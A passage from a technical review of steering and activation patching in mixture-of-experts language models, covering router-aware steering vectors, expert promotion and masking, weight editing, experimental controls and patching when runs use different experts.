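- AffineGaussian multiplies $\Delta\mu$ by $(\Sigma^+)^{1/2}(\Sigma^-)^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma^+$ and $\Sigma^-$ are the covariances of the two sets, and rescales the result to its original length. This stretches the vector in directions where the positive examples vary more than the negative ones.

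AffineGaussian and LDA can give vectors that point in different directions. Suppose $\Delta\mu = (1, 1)$, the positive examples have standard deviations of 2 and 1 in the two coordinates, and the negative examples have a standard deviation of 1 in both. AffineGaussian gives (1.26, 0.63), with the larger component in the first coordinate, but LDA gives a multiple of (0.4, 1), with the larger component in the second. These were the two best estimators on average in both experiments reported below, so it isn't obvious which property of a vector makes it steer well.

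RARE then uses the projection $I - QQ^\top$ from the previous section to remove the router-visible part of the vector, and adds the rest at the edited layers.

That protects the routing at the layer where the vector enters. For later layers, RARE adds a correction against an unedited pass. If $u^0$ is the router's input in the unedited pass and $u'$ is its input in the edited one, the layer continues with

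$$\tilde u = u^0 + (I - QQ^\top)(u' - u^0) = QQ^\top u^0 + (I - QQ^\top)\,u'$$

The router-visible part of $\tilde u$ comes from the unedited pass and the rest from the edited pass, so $W\tilde u = Wu^0$. Suppose the input to the small router above is (1, 2, 3) before the edit and (1.4, 1.5, 5) after it. The correction gives (1, 2, 5), which returns the logits from 1.4 and 2.9 to their clean values of 1 and 3. The right-hand form also saves memory, because it requires storing only the coordinates $Q^\top u^0$. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, that is 128 numbers per layer instead of 2,048.

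### What the correction removes

The correction changes more than the routing. In the example, it reset the first two coordinates, which were 1.4 and 1.5 in the edited run. The experts use those coordinates too, so they lose any part of the steering effect that was there. The correction also erases changes that the model computed in response to the edit. Fixed routing preserves both because the experts process the whole edited vector.

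The loss depends on the model and the hook site. Zhang and colleagues define the method at the router's input. If an implementation applies the correction to the residual stream instead, the losses accumulate across layers. If the routers' visible directions were unrelated, a random vector added once in Qwen3-30B-A3B would keep only about 30% of its length after 37 corrections. In Mixtral, it would keep about 98% after 22 corrections, because each router responds to only eight directions. RARE would offset some of the loss by adding a new vector at many layers.

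RARE's correction holds both the experts and part of their input at clean values, so a null result could come from either. Fixed routing is therefore better for showing that a behaviour changed while the experts stayed the same.

### Results on six models

The table shows averages over the six models. RepE (representation engineering) is a standard steering method that finds its direction with principal component analysis. The five rows below RepE use RARE's routing treatment and differ only in the estimator. A factual edit succeeds if the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one. A neighbouring fact survives if the model still gives its original object the higher probability.

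| Method | TruthfulQA accuracy | Factual edits that succeed | Neighbouring facts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 41.0% | 16.8% | 85.0% |
| RepE | 42.2% | 28.8% | 68.8% |
| RARE, MeanDiff | 46.5% | 80.4% | 13.8% |
| RARE, Probe | 51.5% | 87.3% | 24.9% |
| RARE, LowRank | 43.8% | 72.9% | 10.8% |
| RARE, LDA | 55.8% | 94.8% | 39.5% |
| RARE, AffineGaussian | 58.6% | 96.3% | 22.9% |

AffineGaussian, the default method in Zhang and colleagues' work, raises TruthfulQA accuracy from 41.0% to 58.6%. The test scores the probability the model assigns to given answers, so it doesn't show that the model would write more truthful text. With 200 questions, the standard error of one model's accuracy is about 3.5 points, so RepE's gain of 1.2 points may well be noise.

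Success on the factual edits rose from 16.8% to 96.3%, but preservation of neighbouring facts (last column) fell from 85.0% to 22.9%, so the model also preferred the new object for more than three quarters of the neighbouring facts. This is probably because of how the vectors are built. They contrast texts that end in the new object with texts that end in the old one, so they may make the new object more likely everywhere, and nothing in a constant vector restricts its effect to one subject. Five examples are also too few to determine a covariance matrix with thousands of rows, so LDA and AffineGaussian depend heavily on their regularisation here.

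The gap between RepE and RARE may not come from the clean routing, because the two also use different estimators. On TruthfulQA, the gap is 16.4 points. Within RARE, changing only the estimator moves the average by 14.8 points, from 43.8% with LowRank to 58.6% with AffineGaussian. LowRank, which relies on principal components as RepE does, is only 1.6 points above RepE. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) also suggests that the estimator can matter this much. It reports that its covariance-based vectors beat difference-of-means steering by 75–151% on AxBench, a steering benchmark, with a single vector at a single layer.

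Only one ablation isolates the effect of preserving the routing. It used a refusal task, and preserving the routing made steering considerably more effective on all six models. No equivalent comparison exists for truthfulness or factual editing, so it is unknown how much preserving the routing contributed to those results. Steering can still have side effects when the routing is preserved. In the refusal experiments, RARE lowered accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, from 77.8% to 67.8%.

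### Does routing follow the topic or the behaviour?

RARE assumes that a model can behave differently while using the same experts. Zhang and colleagues support this with three comparisons that all use the Jensen–Shannon divergence between routing distributions.

Three models first received the same request with two different responses, one refusing and one complying. The control compared refusals of different requests.

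| Model | Same request, different behaviour | Different requests, same behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.043 | 0.247 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.014 | 0.349 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.005 | 0.031 |

The request affected routing much more than the behaviour did. This comparison is the most direct of the three because it measures the routing of the response itself.

They also compared coding requests with translation requests, each with and without a prefix that induces a refusal. The prefix changed the routing by 0.010 for coding and 0.035 for translation, while the two tasks differed by 0.415. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the measurement covers the words of the request, and the prefix changes their context but not the words themselves. The two tasks differ in almost every word, since one involves Python and the other Cherokee. The third comparison, of harmful requests with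 benign rewrites, has a similar weakness because each rewrite keeps most of the original wording.

Routing can depend on behaviour even when the average divergence is small, because a behaviour could consistently activate a few experts while the rest of the distribution stays the same. Wang and colleagues found this kind of pattern for reasoning behaviours in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They took the ten experts most associated with a behaviour on one dataset and used them to rank text segments from another. At layer 36, this method ranked a segment with the behaviour above one without it about 77% of the time, where chance is 50%. For planning, reflection and conclusion, six of the top ten experts were the same in all six datasets, which ranged from maths to commonsense questions.

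The two findings are compatible, because topic may account for most of the variation in routing while some behaviours still have their own experts. A router-blind edit therefore suits some behaviours better than others. Refusing or complying may leave the routing mostly unchanged, while a vector for "check your work" may depend on the directions that the projection removes. Ye and colleagues, who proposed the split into visible and blind parts, left open whether the two parts remain separate in a model's later behaviour.

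### Does routing impede steering?

Researchers disagree about whether steering has to account for routing. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, from June 2026, found that routing did not impede steering in three MoE models. RARE's six models include two of these, Mixtral and gpt-oss-20b, so the choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement.

The number of edited layers might matter. The June paper's full-layer edit acts at one chosen location, while RARE edits between 16 and 30 layers. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested how the damage from bad routing depends on how many layers are affected, in *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs*. They shuffled the router logits among the experts in 1, 4 or all 16 layers of OLMoE variants made by merging several fine-tuned models. They then restored the original routes and measured the gain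 on 256 science questions.

| Layers with shuffled routing | Accuracy recovered by restoring the routes |
|---|---|
| 1 | No reliable gain |
| 4 | 12.5–14.8 points |
| 16 | 26.6–32.8 points |

Shuffling is harsher than typical steering, and these models weren't steered. Still, the result fits the idea that a model can tolerate a disturbance at one layer but not at many.

The same paper shows why routing drift can be harmless. Merging had changed 26.5–54.3% of the routed sets. The experts that entered a set had outputs almost unrelated to those of the experts that left, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1 even for the closest pair. Yet the combined outputs of the old and new sets had an average cosine similarity of 0.90–0.98. Experts shared by both sets account for part of this similarity, but random sets with the same overlap and gate weights scored 0.11–0.15 lower, so the router's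 new choices were better substitutes than random ones. Restoring the original routes in these models brought no reliable improvement, and the size of the routing change barely predicted which tokens would benefit. Large drift alone is therefore not enough reason to fix the routing.

The two papers also address slightly different questions. A vector that steers well under free routing might still have worked better under fixed routing. Searching for the best location also favours sites where drift does little damage. RARE's layer selection doesn't favour such sites in this way, because it is based only on how far apart the two behaviours are.

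A direct test would use one model and one estimator to compare editing one layer with editing many, each under free and fixed routing. The steering strength would need separate tuning in all four conditions. If fixed routing helped only when many layers were edited, both papers' findings would hold for their own setups. The number of layers remains only a plausible explanation until someone runs this test.

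### Keeping the routing stable when the weights change

Editing the weights is an alternative to steering for changing a single fact. Editors for dense models often treat an expert-like block as a memory, in which the hidden units $k$ act as the key and the last matrix turns the key into an output. The editor looks for a small change $\Delta$ to that matrix that gives the new output for the chosen key. In an MoE model, such a change also alters the input to later routers on every prompt that uses the edited expert.

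Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MoEEdit*, presented at ICLR 2026, limit this with a projection for each expert. They run the model on prompts that the edit should leave alone, collect each expert's hidden units, and find the directions that these hardly use. The change to expert $n$ then has the form

$$\Delta_n = \hat\Delta_n P_n, \qquad P_n k \approx 0 \text{ for the preserved prompts}$$

where $P_n$ projects onto the unused directions. On the preserved prompts, the expert's output stays almost the same, so the later routers receive almost the same input. The method solves for one expert at a time, because a joint solution for 128 experts would involve inverting a matrix 128 times as wide.

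RARE computes its null space from the router's weights, so the guarantee holds for every input, but only at that router. MoEEdit computes its null spaces from data, and they protect all the later layers at once, but only on prompts similar to the preserved ones.

Gu and colleagues made 1,000 edits to Qwen3-30B-A3B in batches of 50 and compared the sets of experts chosen for each token before and after. They measured similarity as the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either set. With eight experts per token, a similarity of 88% means that about one expert changes for every two tokens, while 24% means that about five of the eight change for each token.

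| Method | Routing similarity on edited prompts | On preserved prompts |
|---|---|---|
| MoEEdit | 87–90% | 87–90% |
| MoEEdit without the projection | 73–74% | 73–74% |
| Four editors designed for dense models | 17–54% | 16–53% |

The projection accounts for about 15 points. Even without it, MoEEdit disturbed the routing less than any of the dense-model editors, so other parts of the method must matter too. MoEEdit also spread its changes over five layers, while the other editors changed only one. The ablation measured the routing but not whether the edits succeeded, so it doesn't show that stable routing improved the edits.

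The edits worked well on this model. On CounterFact, the dataset that RARE also used, 99.3% succeeded, 94.1% carried over to rephrased prompts, and the score on unrelated facts fell only from 84.5% to 81.0%. On gpt-oss-20b, 95.9% succeeded but only 44.1% carried over to rephrased prompts, compared with 58.4% for plain fine-tuning. RARE with AffineGaussian reached 99.0% success on Qwen3-30B-A3B but preserved only 26.5% of neighbouring facts. The test procedures differ, but the gap in preserving other facts is large, and there is good reason to expect one because a weight edit acts mainly when the matching key appears, while a steering vector acts on every token that the hook touches.

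### Choosing a treatment

The steps below start with the cheapest option.

1. If the goal is to change a specific fact, edit the weights and include neighbouring facts among the preserved prompts.
2. For a general behaviour, start with free routing and one edited layer. Try several layers and strengths. If the edit works and the question is only how the steered model behaves, no routing treatment is needed, though the report should still include the drift.
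3. If the effect is weak, repeat the test with fixed routing on text written in advance, where the unedited pass is cheap. If the effect gets much stronger, routing drift was the obstacle. If it stays weak, the problem is more likely the vector, the layer or the strength, so try a different estimator before any further routing treatment.
4. If drift was the obstacle, edit fewer layers and then try the router-blind version of the vector, which costs almost nothing during generation. If that is weak too, add the removed part alone under fixed routing. If it steers the model, the projection was discarding something useful.
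5. If later routers still interfere, generate text with a batch of two and copy the routing from the unedited sequence. RARE's correction also needs an unedited run and constrains the experts' input as well, so it makes sense mainly when the recorded experts handle the full edited vector badly.
6. If the effect appears under free routing but disappears under fixed routing, the vector works by changing the experts. Biasing the router directly is then a more precise tool, and the next section covers it.

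The steering strength needs retuning at each step, because a projected vector is shorter than the original and a strength chosen for one treatment puts the others at a disadvantage. Each version also needs testing on unrelated questions, since a treatment that strengthens the intended effect can also strengthen the side effects.

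## Steering by changing which experts run

An experimenter can also edit the router's scores instead of the activations, so that tokens go to different experts. At the first edited layer, the experts receive the same input as in the unedited run, so any change in that layer's output comes from the choice of experts or their gate weights. From the next layer on, the input differs too, because the new experts have added a different output to the residual stream.

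### Promoting an expert

The edit comes between scoring and selection:

1. Compute the router logits as usual.
2. Raise the logit of each target expert.
3. Select the k experts with the highest edited logits.
4. Compute their gate weights from the edited logits, using the model's own rule.
5. Run the selected experts and any shared experts, and add up their outputs.

In Transformers 5, a hook on the router's output runs too late for step 2, so the edit is usually made in a substitute router class.

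Methods differ mainly in step 2. Athmaram and colleagues add a fixed bias, usually 8. SteerMoE, from *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026), sets the target's logit just above the highest one in the layer. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also uses a softer rule, which adds half the standard deviation of the layer's logits. The table applies each rule to the toy layer from the first section, which has logits of 2.0, 1.5, 1.4 and 0.2 and k = 2.

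| Rule | Edited logit | Gate weight if expert 3 is the target | Gate weight if expert 4 is the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bias | $z_j + 8$ | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Just above the highest | $\max_i z_i + 0.01$ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Half a standard deviation | $z_j + 0.5\,\sigma(z)$ | 0.43 | not selected |

A bias of $s$ multiplies the target's weight relative to every other selected expert by $e^s$. For $s = 8$ this is about 3,000, so the layer effectively uses one expert. The soft rule only brings in experts that were already near the selection cutoff, so it doesn't change the routing of most tokens.

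All three rules change the selection and the gate weight together. To change only the selection, the experimenter can swap one expert for another and keep the old weight. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026), a theory paper on expert sharing, does this in its forcing experiments, where it multiplies the forced expert's output by the replaced expert's gate weight. In the toy layer, replacing expert 2 with expert 4 gives $0.62\,E_1(u) + 0.38\,E_4(u)$. In Transformers 5, a hook can make this swap by editing only the expert numbers in the router's output. The hook should skip tokens that already use the new expert, or that expert will run twice and get both weights.

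Another way to change which experts run is to use DeepSeek's load-balancing bias, which affects only the selection. If the bias brings expert 4 into the toy layer's routed set, the expert's weight still comes from its own logit of 0.2 and is only 0.14.

### Masking an expert

One way to mask an expert is to set its logit to minus infinity before selection, so that the next-best expert takes its place. Other implementations leave the place empty or compute the weights differently. *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compares four implementations. Here is what each does when it masks expert 2 in the toy layer.

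| Implementation | If the model rescales its gate weights | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the expert, use the model's own weight rule | $0.65\,E_1 + 0.35\,E_3$ | $0.58\,E_1 + 0.32\,E_3$ |
| Drop the expert's output, keep the other weights | $0.62\,E_1$ | $0.43\,E_1$ |
| Drop the output, rescale the other weights to sum to one | $1.00\,E_1$ | $1.00\,E_1$ |
| Replace the expert, use the original softmax probabilities | $0.43\,E_1 + 0.24\,E_3$ | $0.43\,E_1 + 0.24\,E_3$ |

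Cheng and colleagues disabled the least active half of the experts in every layer and measured perplexity. The disabled experts are the same within each row of the next table.

| Model | Rescales? | Intact | Replace, own rule | Drop, keep weights | Drop, rescale | Replace, original probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | no | 10.9 | 233 | 799 | 16,073 | 352 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | no | 9.0 | 45 | 17 | 258,622 | 17 |
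| Granite-3.1-3B | yes | 7.9 | 44 | 113 | 74 | 10,302 |
| Granite-3.1-1B | yes | 9.2 | 73 | 256 | 187 | 4,096 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | yes | 8.0 | 10.9 | 11.2 | 11.5 | 112 |

The worst result in each row comes from a weight rule the model wasn't trained with. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the two versions that drop the output keep the same experts, but their perplexities differ by a factor of 15,000.

Steering edits usually touch far fewer experts, but a wrong weight rule does damage even when no expert is masked, because it changes the size of every token's expert output. Cheng and colleagues showed this by changing k, the number of experts per token, in OLMoE with all its experts available. At k = 4, perplexity was 15.3 under the model's own rule and 27,852 when the code rescaled the weights. A steering script with a rescaling step copied from Qwen3 code would break OLMoE at every token. The test from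 the section on live hooks catches this error by running the edited router with an empty list of targets and checking that the logits don't change.

### What a router edit can't reach

A layer runs only k routed experts per token, so promoting more than k targets can't make them all run. If a script sets three targets in the toy layer to the same value just above the maximum, they tie, and the sorting code decides which two run. Bandarkar and colleagues add a little random noise to the edited logits to handle such ties. Wang and colleagues, who use SteerMoE's rule to change how models reason, instead activate at most k experts per layer, keeping those most strongly associated with the behaviour. Promoting exactly k targets is still a drastic edit, since every token then uses the same experts with nearly equal weights. Masking must leave at least k experts unmasked, or some masked ones will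 run anyway.

Router edits leave shared experts untouched, so a shared expert may still contribute to a behaviour even when every routed expert tied to it is masked. The hash-routed layers of DeepSeek-V4 have no scores to edit.

SteerMoE's code converts the router logits to log-probabilities before editing them, to put layers on a common scale. This shifts every logit in a layer by the same amount, which is harmless with a softmax router but would change the gate weights in DeepSeek-V4 before any steering.

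### Forcing a path through Qwen3-30B-A3B

Athmaram and colleagues (November 2026) steered paths of experts, one per layer, instead of single experts. To build a path for a concept, they ran the model on a few tokens that express it, such as "prayer" and "scripture" for religion, and noted which expert scored highest at each layer. The expert that came first most often became that layer's target. During generation they added the bias to each target, by default in layers 16–31, and let the router choose the other seven experts.

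Their clearest result is the colon experiment from the first section, where the clock-time path raised the share of digits in the text from 0.09 to 0.79. But the steered text consists of strings such as "188108824081", so the path seems to promote digits more than times of day.

For religion, they built the path from Chinese words and measured its effect on English words, which share no tokens with the Chinese ones. Over 60 neutral prompts such as "Let me tell you about", the path raised the probability of English religion words to 7.1 times its value under a random path, and to 12.4 times for a second word list that they hadn't used to build anything. The probability was still only about 0.8%, and the generated text hardly changed. A path for money made money words 3.6 times as likely as under the random path, but their share of the text stayed near 1%.

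The researchers think that digits reach the text because writing one makes another more likely. Steering only the first generated token raised the digit share to 0.21, steering the first four raised it to 0.60, and steering all twelve raised it to 0.79. This supports the explanation for digits. They didn't run the same test for religion words, so the other half of the explanation, that writing a concept word doesn't make another more likely, is still a hypothesis.

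Steering had no reliable effect on six of the nine concepts tested: medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion and time. It had a strong effect on religion and money and a weak one on law. Neither the rarity of a concept's words nor the distinctness of their representations explains these differences.

### The expert or its gate weight?

Without the bias, the top-scoring expert in this model has a gate weight of about 0.42. The bias raised the target expert's weight to about 0.96, so the results above could come from the particular experts targeted or from letting any single expert dominate 16 layers.

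The effect of steering depends on both which expert runs and how much gate weight it gets. At a bias of 6, the target expert already ranked first in every steered layer, yet raising the bias to 8 increased the probability of clock-time tokens from 0.139 to 0.457. Since the target couldn't rank any higher, the increase must come from the gate weights. But when Athmaram and colleagues forced either the religion expert or a random one into the routed set at a range of weights, only the religion expert raised the probability of religion words, while the random one left it at or below its normal level.

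The effect is smaller and less certain at a realistic weight. At a weight of 0.42, religion words became 3.45 times as likely as in the unedited model, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 9.8. On the second word list, the interval included 1, or no change. At a weight of 0.125, which is each expert's share when eight experts are weighted equally, the edit had no effect.

The experts received weights of 0.55 and 0.27, higher than these settings, because Qwen3 rescales the weights after the edit. Both figures are consistent with the other seven experts' weights totaling about 0.34 before rescaling; for example, 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.34) = 0.55. An experimenter can deliver a gate weight of exactly $g$ by setting the target expert's weight to $g$ and multiplying the others by a common factor so that they sum to $1 - g$.

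OLMoE doesn't rescale, and there the same bias caused a different problem. It raised the total weight of the routed experts from about 0.4 to 0.98, so each steered layer added much more to the residual stream than usual. The clock-time path then had no effect on the digit share, which stayed at 0.04. When the researchers scaled the steered weights back to the original total, the share rose to 0.28, compared with 0.00 for a random path. The scaling step is

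$$g_i' = g_i^{\mathrm{steered}} \cdot \frac{\sum_j g_j^{\mathrm{unedited}}}{\sum_j g_j^{\mathrm{steered}}}$$

It corrects the size of the layer's output but not the balance between experts, so the target still dominates. The steered text was also still very unlike what OLMoE writes on its own. The unmodified model assigned it a loss of 5.9 nats per token, compared with 0.8 for its own text. Only 4 of 40 outputs began with a valid time.

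The effect of concept steering varied a lot between models. The religion path produced 3.2 times as many religion words as the random path in Qwen1.5-MoE and 1.3 times as many in OLMoE, but only 0.2 times as many in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Athmaram and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's always-active shared experts may be part of the reason. Qwen1.5-MoE also has a shared expert, so shared experts can't be the whole explanation.

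### Does removing an expert undo the behaviour?

Promoting an expert shows what effect it can have, but not whether it has that effect when the router selects it normally. To test this, Athmaram and colleagues removed one naturally selected target expert at one layer and compared that with removing a matched expert, using 64 fill-in-the-blank prompts per concept. Religion words became 0.26 percentage points less likely, but the interval (−0.62 to 0.04) includes zero, so there was no reliable selective effect. The test could hardly have detected an effect for clock times, because the model gave the right kind of token a probability of 99.98% before the edit.

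One would expect removing a single expert to have no measurable effect. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) removed the highest-weighted experts one after another at single layers of OLMoE. At each layer they tested in the first ten, removing seven of the eight active experts raised the average loss by less than 0.083 nats. At the last layer, removing two raised it by 0.155 nats, and removing seven by 0.431. The rest of the model can apparently compensate when an early layer loses most of its active experts. A better test of whether a path is necessary would remove its experts at many layers together, which Athmaram and colleagues propose as the next step.

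### SteerMoE

SteerMoE chooses which experts to steer by comparing how often they run on contrasting texts. If an expert runs on 30% of tokens in texts that show a behaviour and 12% of tokens in texts that show the opposite, its risk difference is 0.18. The method activates the experts with the highest positive scores, deactivates those with the most negative scores, or does both, on every token. Fayyaz and colleagues prefer this difference to a ratio because an expert that goes from 1 activation to 50 has a large ratio but still rarely runs.

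For faithfulness, meaning answers that follow a supplied document, they compared questions with and without the document and counted only the question's tokens, which are identical in both conditions. For safety, they compared refusals with harmful replies to the same request. This comparison is weaker because the refusals came from a list of 12 stock sentences, so some of the selected experts may respond to phrases like "I'm sorry" more than to refusing.

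The next table shows faithfulness accuracy in percent, before and after steering.

| Test | Qwen3-30B-A3B | gpt-oss-120b | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents that contradict each other | 28 → 45 | 74 → 88 | 52 → 55 |
| Document without the answer | 47 → 59 | 37 → 43 | 49 → 28 |
| Document with altered facts (FaithEval) | 52 → 57 | 35 → 42 | 64 → 68 |
| The same (CF-TriviaQA) | 81 → 85 | 52 → 64 | 71 → 79 |
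| The same (MQuake) | 81 → 97 | 83 → 97 | 47 → 74 |
| Ordinary reading comprehension | 95 → 95 | 95 → 98 | 95 → 88 |

Most scores improved. The largest gain was Mixtral's 27 points on MQuake, but Mixtral also lost 21 points on questions the document can't answer and 7 on ordinary comprehension. A likely reason is the size of the edit, which deactivated 100 of Mixtral's 256 experts (39%) but only 500 of Qwen3's 6,144 (8%).

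Steering improved safety most for Qwen3 on harmful requests wrapped in a prompt designed to defeat refusals, where safe responses rose from 7% to 27%. On plain harmful requests, 98–100% of Qwen3's responses were already safe before steering. Mixtral had more room to improve, and its safe responses rose from 66% to 80% on one set of 100 requests and by 3–4 points on two others. The steered models still answered all 100 harmless requests in a test for excessive refusal.

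Fayyaz and colleagues argue that deactivating experts disrupts a model less than activating them. Each token uses only a small share of the experts, so an expert that is forced on takes one of those places for every token, even where it has nothing to contribute. Deactivating an expert leaves many others to choose from. In Qwen3, fluency fell after far fewer activations than deactivations. Even so, their safety edits only activate experts, between 5 and 20 per model.

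### Reasoning and multilingual tasks

Wang and colleagues used the same kind of edit to make reasoning models stop sooner. They started from the experts associated with each reasoning behaviour and chose the edit using separate development problems. Across four models and four benchmarks, the edits cut generated tokens by a median of 30.4%, and accuracy never fell by more than 0.5 points. Editing equally large random sets of experts made the text longer in 14 of the 16 model and benchmark combinations.

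All the selected edits suppressed planning experts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, suppressing 200 of them shortened the reasoning by 22%, whereas suppressing reflection experts lengthened it by 5%, even though reflection is the behaviour that looks most like overthinking. The model still planned, but it more often planned to wrap up instead of starting another check. Steering Qwen3.6-35B-A3B only after its first answer had the same effect as steering throughout, and accuracy on 100 maths problems rose from 84% to 97%. When the researchers lifted the suppression after a short stretch, the postponed check came back. The name of an expert set is therefore a poor guide to the effect of suppressing it.

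Bandarkar and colleagues tried to improve maths and medical answers in languages other than English. Deactivating experts never helped, but promoting experts that often run on English maths or medical text did, as long as it was done only in the middle layers, where routing is most similar across languages.

| Model | Experts promoted for maths | Maths, average of 10 languages | Medicine, average of 13 languages |
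|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 22 | 76.4% → 78.0% | 68.2% → 69.1% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 12 | 57.5% → 58.9% | 57.8% → 58.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 9 | 68.9% → 71.5% | 63.8% → 64.5% |

The gains are small but appear in all six cases. English maths scores fell by 0.4 to 2.4 points in all three models. Extending the edit slightly beyond the middle layers made performance worse. The researchers also tuned the strength and the selection threshold for each model. If the tuning and the test use the same questions, tuning alone can produce gains of this size.

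Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing but Not Thinking*, applied the soft rule to models that read images. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B solved 92.8% of a set of maths problems given as text, but 87.4–89.0% when the same problems were given as images. The drop came mostly from reasoning errors rather than misreading. Promoting the experts that the model often uses for text-only maths problems improved results on complex visual reasoning tasks by up to 3.17%. Finding those experts took only 20 examples.

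### Steering by position in a small model

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, trained small models whose routers work by position. Each expert has a learned point, its centroid, in a 64-dimensional space. The router maps a token into the same space and selects the experts with the most similar directions. To steer, they add the centroid $c_j$ of a chosen expert to the token's position $p$ and rescale the result to length one:

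$$p' = \frac{p + \lambda c_j}{\lVert p + \lambda c_j\rVert}$$

Across 44 prompts, steering towards an expert for time words raised the probability of those words by a median of 321%, and the probability rose on 98% of the prompts. For place words, the median increase was 56%.

Before rescaling, this edit also changes every other expert's score by $\lambda\, c_j \cdot c_i$, so the scores of experts with nearby centroids rise too. That helps explain why two edits in the same layer interfered. Steering towards time words raised their probability by 567% alone, but by only 41% when the researchers added the place expert in the same layer. When they instead added a number expert in a different layer, the increase was still 513%.

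The models have 76–84 million parameters, and each expert reads one direction and writes one direction, so it is far simpler than an expert in Qwen3 or Mixtral. The percentages therefore don't indicate how well steering would work in those models. Ordinary linear routers of the same size supported similar steering, so steering doesn't depend on the position-based router. The advantage of the position-based router is that an experimenter can find related experts from their centroids without running prompts.

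### Controls for a router edit

The basic control is a random path, with one random expert per layer and the same bias. This control needs many random paths, because the model depends on some experts far more than others. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that pruning a few experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B made its output repetitive and destroyed its ability to reason. If a random set of masked experts included one of these, almost any targeted edit would look precise by comparison. Using many random paths, as Athmaram and colleagues did for religion, also shows how much their effects vary.

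Random masks can also be too weak as controls. Ternovtsii and Bilak report that masking one place expert lowered the probability of place words by 23%, while masking a random expert changed nothing. But each token in their models uses at most 12 of 1,024 experts per layer, so a random expert would almost never have run anyway. The control for masking should be an expert that the router selected for the same token.

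A stricter control matches the random expert to the target on how often it runs and how large its outputs are. Athmaram and colleagues' religion path raised religion words by a factor of 3.7 relative to frequency-matched experts, and by 7.4 on the second word list. Relative to experts matched on output size, the factors were 6.6 and 1.5. The 1.5 is much closer to no effect, so some of the apparent effect on the second list may come from the size of the outputs. Experts matched on frequency can still differ in importance. Engmann and colleagues tested whether four usage statistics, including frequency and output size, predict how much the loss rises when an active expert is removed. None did reliably at any of 15 layers across three models, so it's safer to use several matched experts per target.

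Experiments should also control for gate weights. The random or matched control expert should receive the same weight as the target expert, measured after any rescaling. In models that don't rescale, the total weight should stay at its unedited value. An effect that appears only at weights far above those the router normally gives is weak evidence of how the model works without steering.

An edit that fails to steer the model can look like a modest success if it is compared only with a random path. In OLMoE with the total weight preserved, religion words had a probability of 0.30% with the religion path, 0.23% with the random path and 0.32% with no edit. The probability with the religion path was 1.3 times that with the random path only because the religion path lowered it less. Reporting the unedited value alongside the random one prevents this mistake.

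Measuring words for other concepts shows whether an effect is specific. Promoting the nature path in Qwen3 raised religion words and lowered nature words. An experimenter who measured only religion words could have mistaken the nature path for a second religion path.

Finally, next-token probabilities and generated text need separate measurements, since the religion path would look like a success on the probabilities but a failure on the text. For the text, it helps to record both how often the target words appear and the probability the unmodified model assigns to the whole output, because a strong bias can produce the target words in text that the unmodified model would be very unlikely to generate.

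## Activation patching when the two runs use different experts

Patching experiments often compare a clean run, in which the model favors the right answer, with a corrupted run, in which something has weakened that preference. They copy an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run and measure how much of the preference returns. In an MoE model, the two runs may use different experts, and a patch that changes a router's input can also change which experts it selects.

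In practice, the clean and corrupted runs often use different experts. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (Lu, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two runs for 128 prompts in Mixtral. At layer 19, the runs used different pairs of experts for 70 of the prompts.

Suppose the clean run of the toy layer from the first section has its usual logits (2.0, 1.5, 1.4 and 0.2) and uses experts 1 and 2, with gate weights of 0.62 and 0.38. The corrupted run has logits of 2.0, 1.1, 1.6 and 0.2, so it uses experts 1 and 3, with weights of 0.60 and 0.40. Patching the layer's output into the corrupted run includes the contribution of expert 2, which that run never used. Patching the attention output just before the layer gives the router a partly clean, partly corrupted vector. Depending on the swap condition given earlier, the router may switch to expert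 2, keep expert 3, or choose expert 4, which neither run used. If the patch restores the right answer, the cause could be the patched information, the change of experts, or both.

### Separating the input from the routing

A layer's routed output depends on the input $u$ and on the routing (the routed set and gate weights). An experimenter can combine the input from one run with the routing from the other. In this example, each expert outputs a single number. On the clean input, experts 1, 2 and 3 output 5, 3 and 1. On the corrupted input, expert 1 outputs 4 and the others don't change.

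| | Clean routing (experts 1 and 2) | Corrupted routing (experts 1 and 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean input | 4.24 | 3.40 |
| Corrupted input | 3.62 | 2.80 |

Patching the whole output raises the measured value from 2.80 to 4.24. Restoring the clean input first adds 0.60, and then restoring the clean routing adds 0.84. In the opposite order, the routing adds 0.82 and the input adds 0.62. The two orders give different results because the effect of the input depends on which experts process it, so it's best to report both. The mixed combinations require running expert 3 on the clean input and expert 2 on the corrupted one, which neither run did. To measure the effect on the answer, the experimenter writes each of the four outputs into the corrupted run in turn.

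The same issue arises in later layers. An experimenter who fixes the routing must choose which run's routing to use. Using the corrupted run's routing shows what the patch does without any change of experts. Using the clean run's routing restores part of the clean computation even before patching, so the baseline has to be a corrupted run with clean routing and no patch.

Xu and colleagues warn against treating the difference between the free and fixed results as the share of the effect that passes through routing, because changing the routing rule also changes the effect being measured.

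### Removing an expert answers a different question

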